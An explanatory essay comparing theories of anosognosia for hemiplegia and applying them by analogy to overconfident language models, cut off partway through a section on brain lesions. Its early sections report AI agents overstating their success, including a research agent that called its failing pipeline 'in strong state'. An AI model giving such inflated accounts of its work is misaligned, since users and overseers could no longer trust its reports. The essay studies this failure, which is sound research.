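# Monitoring failure or belief-updating failure: two explanations of anosognosia applied to language models that overclaim

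## Anosognosia and overclaiming by language models

People with anosognosia for hemiplegia are paralysed on one side of the body, usually after a stroke in the right half of the brain, but are unaware of the paralysis or deny it. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". According to the review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, he was referring to two patients with paralysed left sides who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis. When asked to move the paralysed arm, one of Babinski's patients replied "Voilà, c'est fait" ("There, it's done"), although the arm had not moved.

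Language models also give wrong accounts of what they can do. Overclaiming here means that a model says it can do, or has done, more than it can or has. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent (a model that can read files and run commands) attempting a software repair. An agent that had only read the code put the chance of success at 72%, another that looked at the work part-way through put it at 78%, and a reviewer of the finished patch put it at 92%. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still put it at 85%, but the patch failed. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, but the reviewers were separate copies judging work they had not done, so the case is not quite that of a patient judging his own arm. Over 100 repair tasks, reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%,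 while the true rate was 35%.

The comparison between patient and model is functional, and covers how each makes claims, checks them against results and revises them. It does not assume that a language model has a body or experiences anything.

### Diagnosis and prevalence

Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia may say they can raise the affected arm, grasp an object, walk or climb stairs. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) describe in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* how many still say this after trying and failing, and how some claim to have made the movement. Awareness can also fluctuate, so a patient who answers correctly may be unaware again moments later.

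The usual bedside measure is a four-point scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. A patient scores 0 if he mentions the paralysis in reply to a general question about his health, and 1 if he mentions it only when the examiner asks about the limb. He scores 2 if he admits it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, for instance by lifting the arm and letting it drop, and 3 if he never admits it. Most researchers count only 2 and 3 as anosognosia. Aimola Davies, White and Davies explain why in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*. In one study, 16 of the 17 patients who scored 1 had simply mentioned another symptom first, and admitted the paralysis as soon as someone asked about it.

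In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) provide the best evidence on how common the disorder is and how long it lasts. They enrolled patients as they arrived in hospital and then followed them. From 337 stroke patients, they recruited 58 with right-hemisphere damage and a weak or paralysed left arm. Three days after the stroke, 32% had anosognosia, falling to 18% at one week and 5% at six months.

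The percentages fall steeply, but they do not describe one fixed group. Vocat and colleagues examined 50 patients at three days, 44 at one week and 19 at six months, and only 14 took part all three times. The 5% at six months is one patient out of 19. A few patients had also regained nearly normal strength by the later examinations, so they had little weakness left to deny. Without them, the later figures are 21% and 7%. Only 21 of the 50 patients were fully paralysed at three days, and some researchers would restrict the diagnosis to such patients, since someone with a weak arm who says he can move it is partly right.

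Other studies report rates from 15% to 54.1%, and Beccherle and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method. The cut-off alone can account for much of this, since counting a score of 1 as anosognosia would raise the figure at three days from 32% to 50%. Reliance on speech also matters, because most studies leave out or undercount patients with left-hemisphere damage, which often impairs language. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead of an interview, 40% of 33 such patients showed signs of the disorder.

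### "I can do this", "I did this", "I could do this next time"

A patient or a model can make three claims about a task: "I can do this" before the attempt, "I did this" after the attempt but before anyone else has judged it, and "I could do this next time", which is a claim about ability informed by the attempt. Expressed as numbers, these are the prior, retrospective and posterior estimates. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right, and both explanations of anosognosia have to be tested on the differences between these estimates.

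Bedside interviews already separate a patient's claim about her ability from her claim about an attempt. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, asked patients whether they could wave with their left hand and then said, "Please do it for me now. Have you done it?" In the interview they used to classify patients, someone who denies the paralysis scores 1 if she admits that she failed to reach the examiner's hand and 2 if she does not. Both patients have anosognosia by this measure, but only the one who scores 2 also claims to have made the movement.

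False claims of having moved are common enough to study. In *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, five of 11 patients with recent right-hemisphere strokes claimed movements that had not taken place. When CR, a patient whose case *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes, tried to move her paralysed arm, "after a few seconds she appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

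Some patients correctly judge whether they made a movement, then go back to believing that they are not paralysed. Aimola Davies and colleagues recount a study of 55 patients by Willanger and others, in which 25 did not report their paralysis before an examiner asked them to move the limb. Fourteen of the 25 went on denying it through at least three demonstrations. The other eleven admitted that they could not move the limb, or had difficulty doing so, but the admission did not usually last. Those eleven seem to have noticed the failure, so their problem lies in what happened afterwards.

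Vocat and colleagues measured this by asking patients to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on tasks such as combing their hair or opening a bottle. In the first days after the stroke, 69% overrated themselves before trying, 54% just after and 47% a quarter of an hour later. Trying evidently corrected some patients, but many still overrated themselves. At one week the shares were 52%, 53% and 55%, so trying no longer made a visible difference. No patient overrated the healthy right hand, which is evidence against a general habit of boasting. However, the later ratings were of how the attempt had gone, so they reveal more about what patients believed they had done than about what they believed they could do next time.

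The task also has to stay the same from one claim to the next. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe an 89-year-old woman who rated the strength of her left arm at zero out of ten and that of her left leg at two, but insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided. She had accepted the impairment but not its consequences. If an examiner had asked about her arm before the attempt and about the stairs after it, her answers would have differed because the question changed, and they would not have shown whether she had learned anything.

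Researchers have put all three questions to models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, showed models 1,140 short programming problems and asked each model, before any attempt, how likely it was to solve them. Every model overestimated its chances. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, includes a false "I did this" claim. One agent reported that its "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return, the score it was trying to raise, was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline method.

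Barkan and colleagues tested claims of the form "I could do this next time" by offering models nine paid programming jobs in a row, chosen so that each model had an even chance of being able to do any one of them. Whenever a model took a job, it learned immediately whether its code had passed, and it could still see the earlier results when considering later jobs. At the ninth job, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, though some estimates had fallen considerably. Because the models were told when they had failed, the result is evidence about how they respond to bad news, but little evidence about whether they would have noticed the failures on their own.

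### Calibration, AUROC, hidden states and probes

One measure of how good a set of self-ratings is is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks and solves seventy is well calibrated. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers were not well calibrated, since their stated confidence was 73% and their actual success rate was 35%.

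AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a model solves two tasks it had rated 90 and 60, and fails two it had rated 70 and 40. The success has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.58 for the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.70. That range includes 0.5, so the reviewers' ratings may have carried no information about which patches worked.

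A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A model that rates every task at 35% and solves 35% of them is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gives 99% to every task it gets right and 95% to every task it gets wrong has an AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident. The second model matters more for the comparison with patients, because something in it distinguishes failure from success and affects its stated confidence, but far too little. Even so, a good AUROC does not prove that a model has detected its mistakes, because a model can also achieve one by giving lower ratings to tasks that look hard, whether or not it solved them.

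Stated ratings also may not match whatever guides a model's decisions, as Barkan and colleagues acknowledge, although in their experiment the ratings predicted quite well which jobs a model would accept. Researchers can look inside a language model in a way they cannot with a patient. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or piece of a word. For example, when a model has just written "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, its hidden state for that word at the middle layer may be a list of about four thousand numbers.

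A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Researchers might collect the hidden states at the end of a thousand answers, label each answer right or wrong, train the probe on those examples, and test it on new answers. If it separates right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85, say, then the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it rates itself.

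### Never registered, or registered and not used?

Aimola Davies and colleagues treat anosognosia as a failure of belief, distinct from a failure to experience the paralysis when trying to move. They argue that, in principle, a patient who has lost the sense of where his arm is might feel no failure when he tries to lift it and still conclude from other evidence that it is paralysed. Another patient might feel the failure each time but never form a lasting belief that the arm is paralysed, because nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. If both are possible, we cannot tell from the sentence "I can move my arm" which fault produced it.

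Anosognosia might result from either of two failures. In a monitoring failure, the patient's brain produces no usable signal that the movement did not happen, so the error goes undetected. In a belief-updating failure, the brain detects the error but does not revise the patient's general belief about what they can do. The first explanation usually comes from the comparator account of movement, while the two-factor and predictive-coding accounts put more emphasis on how the brain evaluates and revises beliefs.

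A model that overclaims may likewise have failed to detect its error or failed to update its beliefs. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) already applies the term to models that fail to report that their own weights have been compressed. The research agent with the "strong" pipeline shows how hard the two failures are to tell apart from a transcript. It made confident statements after changing code and launching jobs, without having run any check that could have contradicted them, which looks like a monitoring failure. But agents in the same test also saw poor intermediate results and blamed the settings or too short a training run, without questioning the method. In those cases, the agents had noticed the bad results but kept their claims.

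## How the monitoring and belief-updating explanations work

The monitoring explanation starts from how a healthy brain tracks its own movements. Most versions use a computational model of motor control that Daniel Wolpert published in 1997, in which the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what happens. The belief-updating explanation concerns the next stage, when a person draws a conclusion about her abilities from a movement that went wrong.

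### How the brain checks a movement

Suppose a healthy woman decides to lift a cup with her left hand. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) describes the steps that follow. Her intention leads the motor system to send a command to her muscles and a copy of that command, called the efference copy, to the forward model. The forward model predicts what the movement will feel and look like, such as the weight in her fingers, the pull at her elbow and the cup rising into view. When her muscles contract, her skin, joints and eyes supply the actual feedback, which the comparator compares with the prediction. If they match, nothing more happens. If they differ, perhaps because someone has glued the cup to the table, the comparator produces a mismatch signal, which she can use to adjust her grip and to realise that the cup has not moved.

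In this model, the sense of having moved rests mainly on the prediction, and feedback matters only when it doesn't match. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes two supporting findings from healthy volunteers. Benjamin Libet found that people become aware of a hand movement before the muscles begin to contract. Haggard and Magno applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the cortex that controls the right hand, which delayed the hand's movement considerably but hardly changed when people thought they had moved. If awareness depended on feedback from the hand, people should have reported moving later.

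Healthy people also miss many of their own errors. *The psychology of volition* describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which volunteers steered a cursor straight ahead while the screen misled them about where their hand was, so they had to move the hand slightly to one side. They made the correction, but were unaware of it as long as the deviation was below about 15 degrees. According to *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, comparators normally detect small errors like these without the person knowing, and only large discrepancies reach consciousness. So when monitoring fails in a patient, part of his brain may still have reacted to the failed movement, even though he could not use that reaction when judging himself.

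### Where the check could fail

Several groups have used this model to explain anosognosia, and they disagree about which part the stroke has damaged. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman and his colleagues argue that when an examiner asks the patient to raise his left arm, he never forms the intention to raise it. On their account, the motor system then issues no command, so the forward model makes no prediction. The patient's comparator works normally, but it detects no mismatch when the arm stays still because the forward model predicted no movement. A healthy person sitting with her hands in her lap gets no mismatch signal for the same reason. Because the patient never tries to move the arm, he doesn't discover the paralysis and goes on believing what he believed before the stroke.

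Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Wolpert proposed almost the opposite in 2000. In their account, the patient does form the intention to move, and his motor system issues the command and predicts the result. Because the sense of moving depends mainly on the prediction, he has the normal experience of starting to raise his arm. He does not notice that the prediction is wrong, and they tentatively suggest that this is because he lacks the feedback that would contradict it. The stroke may have damaged the brain areas that process the feedback, or he may have spatial neglect, a failure to notice or respond to things on the side opposite the brain damage.

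Anna Berti and her colleagues also hold that the patient forms the intention and the prediction, but they think the damage is in the comparator, which they locate in the premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement. They rule out neglect as a cause. The two proposals should lead to different predictions about a patient who has normal sensation in the arm and is looking straight at it. If the problem is a lack of feedback, he should notice that the arm has not moved. If the comparator is broken, feedback will not repair it, although he might still find out in some other way that the arm has not moved.

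Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that Heilman's account has difficulty explaining why some patients not only fail to notice their paralysis but also claim to have moved. It is hard to see how someone who never intended to move could think they had. Under the other two accounts, we would expect this false experience, because the prediction of movement is intact and nothing contradicts it. The patient CR, who seemed satisfied after trying to move her paralysed arm, fits both accounts well. But many patients with anosognosia don't claim to have moved, so Heilman could still be right about some of them.

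Another possibility is that the feedback arrives but an unusually strong intention to move overrides it. Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues (2022), in *The ‘healthy side’ of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, distinguish this from a general impairment of monitoring. A patient with too strong an intention should have an exaggerated feeling of control over a movement whether or not the feedback matches what he intended. If his monitoring is impaired instead, his feeling of control should be normal when the feedback matches his intention and abnormal only when it conflicts.

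### Whether a monitoring failure is enough

The comparator checks one movement at a time, but "I can move my arm" is a belief about ability, and a patient has many other sources of evidence about it. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, list some of the evidence that patients with anosognosia disregard: they can no longer manage many everyday activities, they fall more often than other stroke patients, and doctors and the people around them tell them about the paralysis. A broken comparator could explain why a patient does not feel his arm fail to rise, but not why he still believes he can move it after a week of such evidence.

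Cocchini and colleagues accept that an inability to detect discrepancies can account for patients' mistakes during a movement, but consider it "insufficient" to explain the whole pattern of symptoms. For example, it doesn't explain why some patients who deny their paralysis carry out tasks in ways that suggest they know about it. However, a recent review, *The neurological implications of metacognition*, still explains anosognosia by a model in which comparators fail to detect mismatches between intended and actual performance, possibly with emotional factors that make awareness intolerable.

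The main alternative adds a second deficit. Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005) applied the two-factor theory of delusions to anosognosia for hemiplegia. In this theory, a delusion requires one deficit that prompts the false belief and another, in the evaluation of beliefs, that keeps the person from rejecting it. Neither deficit should be enough alone. Someone with only the first would have a strange experience but dismiss the false belief after considering it, while someone with only the second would be bad at rejecting false beliefs but have no particular reason to adopt this one.

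Anosognosia is an unusual delusion because the patient does not have to acquire a new belief. His belief that he can move his left arm was true until his stroke, so *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024) calls anosognosia a "continued-belief" delusion. The first factor only has to remove the experience that would normally have ended the belief. It is an impairment of the motor control system that leaves the patient with no immediate bodily experience of failing when he tries to move his arm. He may even have an illusory experience of success. The second factor prevents him from using other evidence, such as everyday mishaps, to evaluate and reject the belief. Candidates for this factor include impairments of memory, executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking), working memory and error detection.

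The first factor is a monitoring failure, much like the one in the comparator accounts. Two-factor theorists can accept nearly everything that Frith or Berti proposes about the motor system, but they deny that it is enough to explain anosognosia. The decisive case would be a patient who does not feel his movements fail but still knows that he is paralysed, which Aimola Davies and colleagues consider possible. There should be no such patients if monitoring failure is sufficient, but quite a few if the two-factor account is right. Doctors will not have noticed anything unusual about them because they answer the bedside questions correctly.

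A comparator theorist could reply that a vivid experience of moving might be more convincing than anything a doctor says. This is plausible for patients who feel the arm move, but the theorist would then be accepting much of the belief-updating explanation, because the reply is about how patients weigh one kind of evidence against another. It also doesn't cover patients who have no such experience when they try to move.

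Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that a patient may deny that his arm is paralysed while admitting that his leg is. One might object to the two-factor account that a general deficit in evaluating beliefs ought to affect both beliefs. The two-factor theorist can reasonably answer that a patient who still feels his leg fail learns about the leg directly, so his poor reasoning misleads him only about the arm, where he lacks that experience. It is more awkward that the candidates for the second factor include error detection. If the second deficit can be a failure to detect errors, then some patients with two deficits would have two monitoring failures, one in the motor system and one more general, and the contrast between monitoring and belief updating would not apply to them.

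Patrik Vuilleumier's version is looser. He divides the process into appreciation, belief and check, or ABC. Appreciation covers the sensory and attentional abilities through which a patient experiences the deficit, such as proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) and attention to the left side. Belief covers the expectations the patient falls back on when the experience is unclear, and check covers the steps a person would normally take to verify them, such as looking at the arm or trying again. According to Caronna (2011), in *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, whether a deficit in appreciation makes a patient unaware of the paralysis depends on how severe the dysfunction in belief and check is. This allows for patients who deny their paralysis even though they have lost little proprioception and show no neglect. In Caronna's reading, their main deficit is in belief or check.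 A strict two-factor account would have to find some other first factor for them.

### Prior beliefs and prediction errors

All of these accounts divide the fault between separate parts. Fotopoulou, in *Time to get rid of the ‘Modular’ in neuropsychology*, objects that proposals with two or more factors combine them by "pure addition", putting some higher-level impairment on top of a sensory one. She wants a single process, taken from predictive coding, to account for both.

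According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input from its prior beliefs about the world. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain can reduce this difference, called the prediction error, by revising the belief or by acting so that the input changes to match the belief. This happens at many levels at once. Lower levels pass errors up and higher levels pass predictions down, so the same process covers a sensation in the hand and the belief "of course I can walk". The comparator is a special case, restricted to movement. Healthy people balance prior beliefs against sensory input, so that their beliefs are firm enough to make sense of noisy input but still open to change. Fotopoulou suggests that anosognosia is a disturbance of this balance in favour of old beliefs.

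She describes five ways in which it could happen, and a patient may have several of them:

- The patient cannot test his beliefs about the arm by moving it. This cannot be sufficient, since everyone with hemiplegia has the same problem and only a minority have anosognosia.
- The prediction errors are weak or absent, because the stroke has damaged sensation from the left side or the bodily feelings that would normally accompany a failure.
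- Learning is impaired, perhaps by damage to the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and memory, so that errors do not produce lasting changes.
- The brain misjudges how reliable the errors are. Fotopoulou connects this with damage to circuits that depend on dopamine.
- The patient's beliefs about himself were unusually resistant to change before the stroke, so that he would always have needed large and sustained errors to revise them.

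Weak or absent errors are a form of monitoring failure, while impaired learning, misjudged reliability and resistant beliefs all affect what happens once an error has been generated. Fotopoulou calls the account speculative and says it still needs computational modelling and testing. Because its five disruptions can combine freely, the account could also fit almost any patient. To make it testable, researchers have to predict how much a given patient should change his mind, and then see whether he does.

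### The update rule

Kirsch and colleagues do this with a standard equation from Bayesian statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new belief = old belief + [evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)] × (observation − old belief)

The last bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The fraction, a weight between 0 and 1, determines how much of that gap the new belief closes. Precision is the reliability given to a belief or to evidence, calculated as 1 divided by the variance. If the patient's estimate of his ability has a standard deviation of one point, its precision is 1, and if the standard deviation is half a point, its precision is 4. When both the belief and the evidence follow a bell curve, the equation gives exactly the same result as Bayes' theorem.

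Suppose two patients each rate their ability to button a shirt with both hands at 8 out of 10. Both try, fail, and rate the attempt at 1, so the prediction error is 1 − 8 = −7. For the first patient, the evidence has a precision of 4 and the prior belief a precision of 1. The error gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the new belief is 8 − 0.8 × 7 = 2.4, so he now doubts that he can button a shirt. For the second patient, the evidence has a precision of 1 and the prior belief a precision of 9. The weight is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the new belief is 8 − 0.1 × 7 = 7.3, so he is nearly as confident as before.

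A small weight can be appropriate. If someone who has buttoned shirts for sixty years fumbles once in the dark, the equation would give that failure little weight, and he should not conclude that he has lost the ability. But a stroke changes the body, so experience from before it should count for much less afterwards. On this account, a patient with anosognosia either overestimates the reliability of his old belief or underestimates the reliability of the new evidence.

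Researchers cannot measure a patient's precision directly, so Kirsch and colleagues used two substitutes when predicting patients' ratings in a bedside task. One was the patient's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5. Confidence in the prior estimate stood for prior precision, and confidence in the retrospective estimate for evidence precision. A patient who is extremely confident in both gets a weight of 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5 and should end up at 4.5. Unless a patient has no confidence in his judgement of the attempt, the smallest weight is 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17, so this version cannot produce the 7.3 in the example.

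The other substitute was the severity of the patient's neglect. In predictive coding, paying attention to something means raising the precision of the errors it produces, so a patient who neglects his left side should give little weight to errors there. The weight in this version is 1/(1 + neglect score). Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier fraction by evidence precision gives 1/(1 + prior precision/evidence precision), and the neglect score replaces that ratio. A patient with no neglect has a weight of 1 and should adopt his rating of the attempt as his new belief. If the formula uses the 0 to 100 scale that Kirsch and colleagues describe, a score of 9 reduces the weight to 0.1. This version ignores how confident the patient says he is.

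After each attempt, the updated belief becomes the prior for the next one, and its precision is the sum of the two precisions that went into it. The patient with a weight of 0.1 starts with a prior precision of 9, and each failure adds evidence with a precision of 1. After nine failures, all rated 1, his belief has fallen to 4.5, and after thirty it is 2.6. A patient with a small weight therefore learns, but slowly. Fotopoulou suggests that such gradual updating could account for patients who recover awareness without treatment. It does not fit patients who admit a failure and are soon as confident as ever. Explaining those patients would require something else, such as the learning impairment on Fotopoulou's list.

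### Why the final belief does not reveal the cause

Three hypothetical patients each rate themselves 8 before trying to button the shirt. The first notices that he has failed and rates the attempt at 1, but gives this evidence a weight of only 0.01, so his new belief is 7.93. The second has no usable mismatch signal, so the equation has no observation to use and his belief stays at 8. The third has the illusion of having buttoned the shirt quite well. His observation is 8, so the prediction error is zero and his belief stays at 8 whatever weight he gives the evidence.

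If an examiner asks only "How well could you do this now?", all three answer 8. The mathematics does not distinguish them either, since a missing observation has the same effect on the new belief as an observation with a precision of zero. The difference appears only if the examiner also asks how the attempt went, before telling the patient anything about it. The patient who gave the failure no weight says 1. The patient with the illusion says 8, and the one with no signal probably does too, because he can rely only on what he expected.

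With all three ratings one can calculate the update weight, which is the share of the gap between the prior and retrospective estimates that the posterior estimate closes:

update weight = (prior − posterior) / (prior − retrospective)

Ratings of 8, 1 and 7.3 give an update weight of 0.7/7 = 0.1. Ratings of 8, 8 and 8 give 0/0, which is undefined, so we cannot tell whether a patient who never registered the failure would have updated his belief properly if he had. He may have a monitoring failure alone or an updating failure as well. A small gap between the first two ratings causes a milder form of the same problem. Ratings of 8, 7 and 7 give an update weight of 1, the maximum, although the patient has changed his mind by only one point.

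However, the retrospective estimate can reflect more than the mismatch signal. A patient whose comparator has failed may still say "1" because he can see his hand lying on the table, or because being asked how well he did made him suspicious. A low rating shows that he registered the failure somehow, but not that his motor system detected it.

Predictive coding raises a deeper problem, since the experience of an attempt may itself result from weighing a prediction against feedback. Suppose a patient's motor system predicts a result of 8, the true result is 0, and the feedback gets a weight of 0.05. He will experience the attempt as 8 − 0.05 × 8 = 7.6, and his belief about his ability cannot fall below that, however readily he revises it. Another patient may give the feedback a weight of 0.9 and experience the attempt as 0.8, but give that experience a weight of only 0.1 when revising the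 belief, which then falls from 8 to about 7.3. The first case looks like a monitoring failure and the second like a belief-updating failure, although both come from giving evidence too little weight, at different levels. If Fotopoulou is right, the two explanations are still worth telling apart, but they differ in where the updating goes wrong.

### How predictive coding differs from two separate deficits

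Like Fotopoulou, Kirsch and colleagues criticize earlier models for making the relation between factors "merely cumulative". In those models, anosognosia requires damage to at least two independent modules, so a doctor could in principle test for each deficit separately, and a patient with both would be anosognosic. The update rule does not require two independent deficits. It combines evidence and prior belief in a single ratio, so the effect of disrupting one depends on the state of the other.

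Suppose evidence precision is 9 and prior precision is 1. The weight on the evidence is 0.9, and a patient who started at 8 and observed 1 ends up at 1.7. If the stroke reduces evidence precision to 3, the weight becomes 0.75 and the belief 2.75. If instead evidence precision stays at 9 and prior precision rises to 3, the weight and belief are the same. Each disruption alone therefore leaves the patient about one point too optimistic compared with 1.7. With both disruptions, the weight is 0.5 and the belief 4.5, which is 2.8 points too high and more than the sum of the two separate errors.

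One disruption can also be enough if it is severe. If evidence precision fell to 1/9 and the prior remained at 1, the weight would be 0.1 and the belief 7.3, even though nothing would be wrong with how the patient holds his beliefs. On the two-factor account, a patient who evaluates beliefs normally should discover his paralysis no matter how badly his monitoring has failed, but on the predictive-coding account he may not, if all the evidence that reaches him is weak enough. Fotopoulou leaves open whether sensory loss alone is ever enough to cause anosognosia.

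The difference also changes how to interpret the neuropsychological evidence. Some patients have sensory loss or neglect without anosognosia, and others have anosognosia without one or the other of these deficits. Many researchers concluded that such deficits are not a cause of anosognosia, or are only a background condition, but this does not follow if several disruptions affect one ratio. Sensory loss could be a major cause in a patient with strong prior beliefs, have no noticeable effect in a patient with flexible ones, and be absent in a third patient whose beliefs are so firm that even good evidence does not change them.

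The contrast is less sharp than Fotopoulou suggests, because some two-factor accounts let the deficits vary in degree. In Vuilleumier's version, the effect of poor appreciation depends on how severe the problems with belief and check are, so the factors already interact. The update rule specifies the form of that interaction, which makes any error in its predictions measurable.

### What each account predicts

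The accounts make different predictions for a completely paralysed patient who gives all three estimates with no comment from the examiner. They all predict a high prior estimate, because each is meant to explain why the old belief survived the stroke. The comparator accounts explain a high retrospective estimate, but they include nothing that would stop a patient who noticed the failure from learning from it. So if the retrospective estimate is low and the posterior estimate goes back up, a comparator failure cannot be the whole explanation. The predictions of Heilman's account and the two-factor account are the least certain. Heilman does not explain what a patient who never tried to move would say about the attempt, and the two-factor prediction depends on whether the patient looks at his arm.

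| Account | Prior estimate | Retrospective estimate | Posterior estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman: no intention, so no prediction | High | Probably high, but without a feeling of having moved | High |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert: prediction intact, feedback missing or neglected | High | High, often with a claim to have moved; low if the patient takes in feedback from the arm | Close to the retrospective estimate |
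| Berti: prediction intact, comparator damaged | High | High, often with a claim to have moved, even if feedback from the arm is good | Close to the retrospective estimate |
| Two-factor: no experience of failure, and impaired evaluation of beliefs | High | High if the patient goes by bodily experience; possibly low if he sees that the arm is still | High in both cases |
| Vuilleumier: appreciation, belief and check | High | High if appreciation is poor; lower if it is good | High if belief or check is badly impaired; otherwise low |
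| Predictive coding, with weak or absent errors | High | High | High |
| Predictive coding, with a low weight on errors | High | Low | Near the prior estimate, falling slowly over repeated attempts |
| Predictive coding, with impaired learning | High | Low | May be low straight after the attempt, then high again later |

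## What experiments and brain lesions show in stroke patients

According to both Frith's and Berti's accounts, the motor system of a patient with anosognosia still plans movements of the paralysed arm and predicts their results, but the patient fails to notice that the arm has not moved. Researchers have tested both claims, but usually on only a few patients, because the disorder is fairly rare and people who have just had a stroke tire quickly. The belief-updating explanation has had fewer direct tests, and much of the evidence for it comes from one study with 11 anosognosic patients.

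### A false hand that did not move

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe an experiment that Fotopoulou and colleagues published in 2008. Four patients with anosognosia and four who knew they were paralysed saw a realistic rubber hand in place of their own paralysed left hand, and all of them took it for their own. On some trials the patient had to try to move the hand. On others she expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. The experimenters could move the rubber hand or leave it still, whatever the patient intended, and then they asked, "Did your left hand move?"

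When patients tried to move a hand and it stayed still, those with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that it had moved. They readily acknowledged that it had stayed still when they had expected the experimenter to move it or had expected no movement. The other patients did not claim to have moved a motionless hand, whatever they had intended.

The rubber hand stayed in the same place throughout, so neglect of the left side cannot explain why patients noticed its stillness in one condition and not in another. The result also counts against the idea that these patients simply lacked feedback, since they could see the hand and used what they saw when they had not been trying to move it. It fits equally well with Berti's proposal that the comparator is damaged and with the idea that the intention is strong enough to override the feedback.

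However, a spoken "yes" may not describe an experience. A man who is sure he can move his hand, and knows he has just tried, might infer that it moved. His false "yes" could then come from never having revised his belief that he can move it. An experiment with four anosognosic patients and a yes-or-no question cannot rule this out.

### Drawing with a hand that cannot move

Some experiments avoid the problem by measuring what the patient's good hand does. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the plan for the other. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, used this effect to test whether patients with anosognosia plan movements of the paralysed hand.

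Blindfolded participants drew lines with the right hand, either alone or while trying to draw circles with the left. Three patients had anosognosia, five were paralysed but aware of it, and two had motor neglect, meaning they had normal strength in the left arm but hardly used it. Ten healthy people served as a comparison. When the anosognosic patients tried to draw circles with the left hand, their lines became oval, about as much as those of healthy people who were really moving both hands, but the other patients' lines did not. The anosognosic patients rated their own performance 3, 4 and 4, while the healthy people rated theirs 4 and the aware patients 0.

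Pia, Garbarini and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal coupling due to illusory movements in bimanual actions*, found a similar effect on timing. When patients with anosognosia reached for an easy target with the good hand while supposedly reaching for a difficult one with the paralysed hand, the good hand slowed down. Patients without anosognosia did not slow down.

These results are hard to reconcile with Heilman's view that the patient never forms an intention to move. The main physiological evidence for his view comes from 1994, when Gold and colleagues recorded activity in the chest muscles, which normally contract on both sides of the body when someone uses either arm. In one patient with anosognosia, neither side contracted when he was supposed to squeeze with his weak left hand, but both did when he squeezed with his right. According to Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, the patient could squeeze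 a little with his left hand, so Berti and colleagues doubt the diagnosis. They made a similar recording from the neck muscles of a patient with anosognosia, and the left muscle contracted when the patient tried to reach with the left arm.

Patients also seem able to work out how the paralysed hand would have to move. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis showed eight anosognosic patients, ten aware patients and 22 healthy people pictures of a wooden handle at various angles, and asked how they would grip it. They compared the answers for the left hand with the way the good right hand gripped a real handle, since the two hands are mirror images. Both groups of patients were right about 80% of the time. Healthy people did better, but the two patient groups did not differ in a way that could explain why only one denied the paralysis.

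On the comparator accounts, a patient who knows that he is paralysed also plans the movement, and then notices that it has not happened. His right-hand lines in the drawing experiment should therefore become oval too, but those of the five aware patients did not. Perhaps people who know that an arm is paralysed do not seriously try to draw with it. If so, the motor plan follows from the belief "I can move my arm", and the oval lines do not explain why unaware patients still hold that belief.

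Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, watched patients attempt two-handed actions such as opening a bottle. The two patients who were aware of their paralysis put the bottle between their legs and opened it with the good hand. The two with anosognosia gripped the cap and turned it, as if the left hand were holding the bottle. They behaved this way in all six tasks that had a one-handed solution, so they showed no sign of the hidden knowledge of their paralysis that other researchers have found in some patients.

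### Is the comparator in the premotor cortex?

In 2005, Berti and colleagues found anatomical evidence for the monitoring explanation. In people who denied their paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, the damage affected premotor areas 6 and 44 but usually spared the neighbouring supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, which contribute to the intention to move. This pattern fits the idea that the patients could still plan a movement but not compare the plan with the result.

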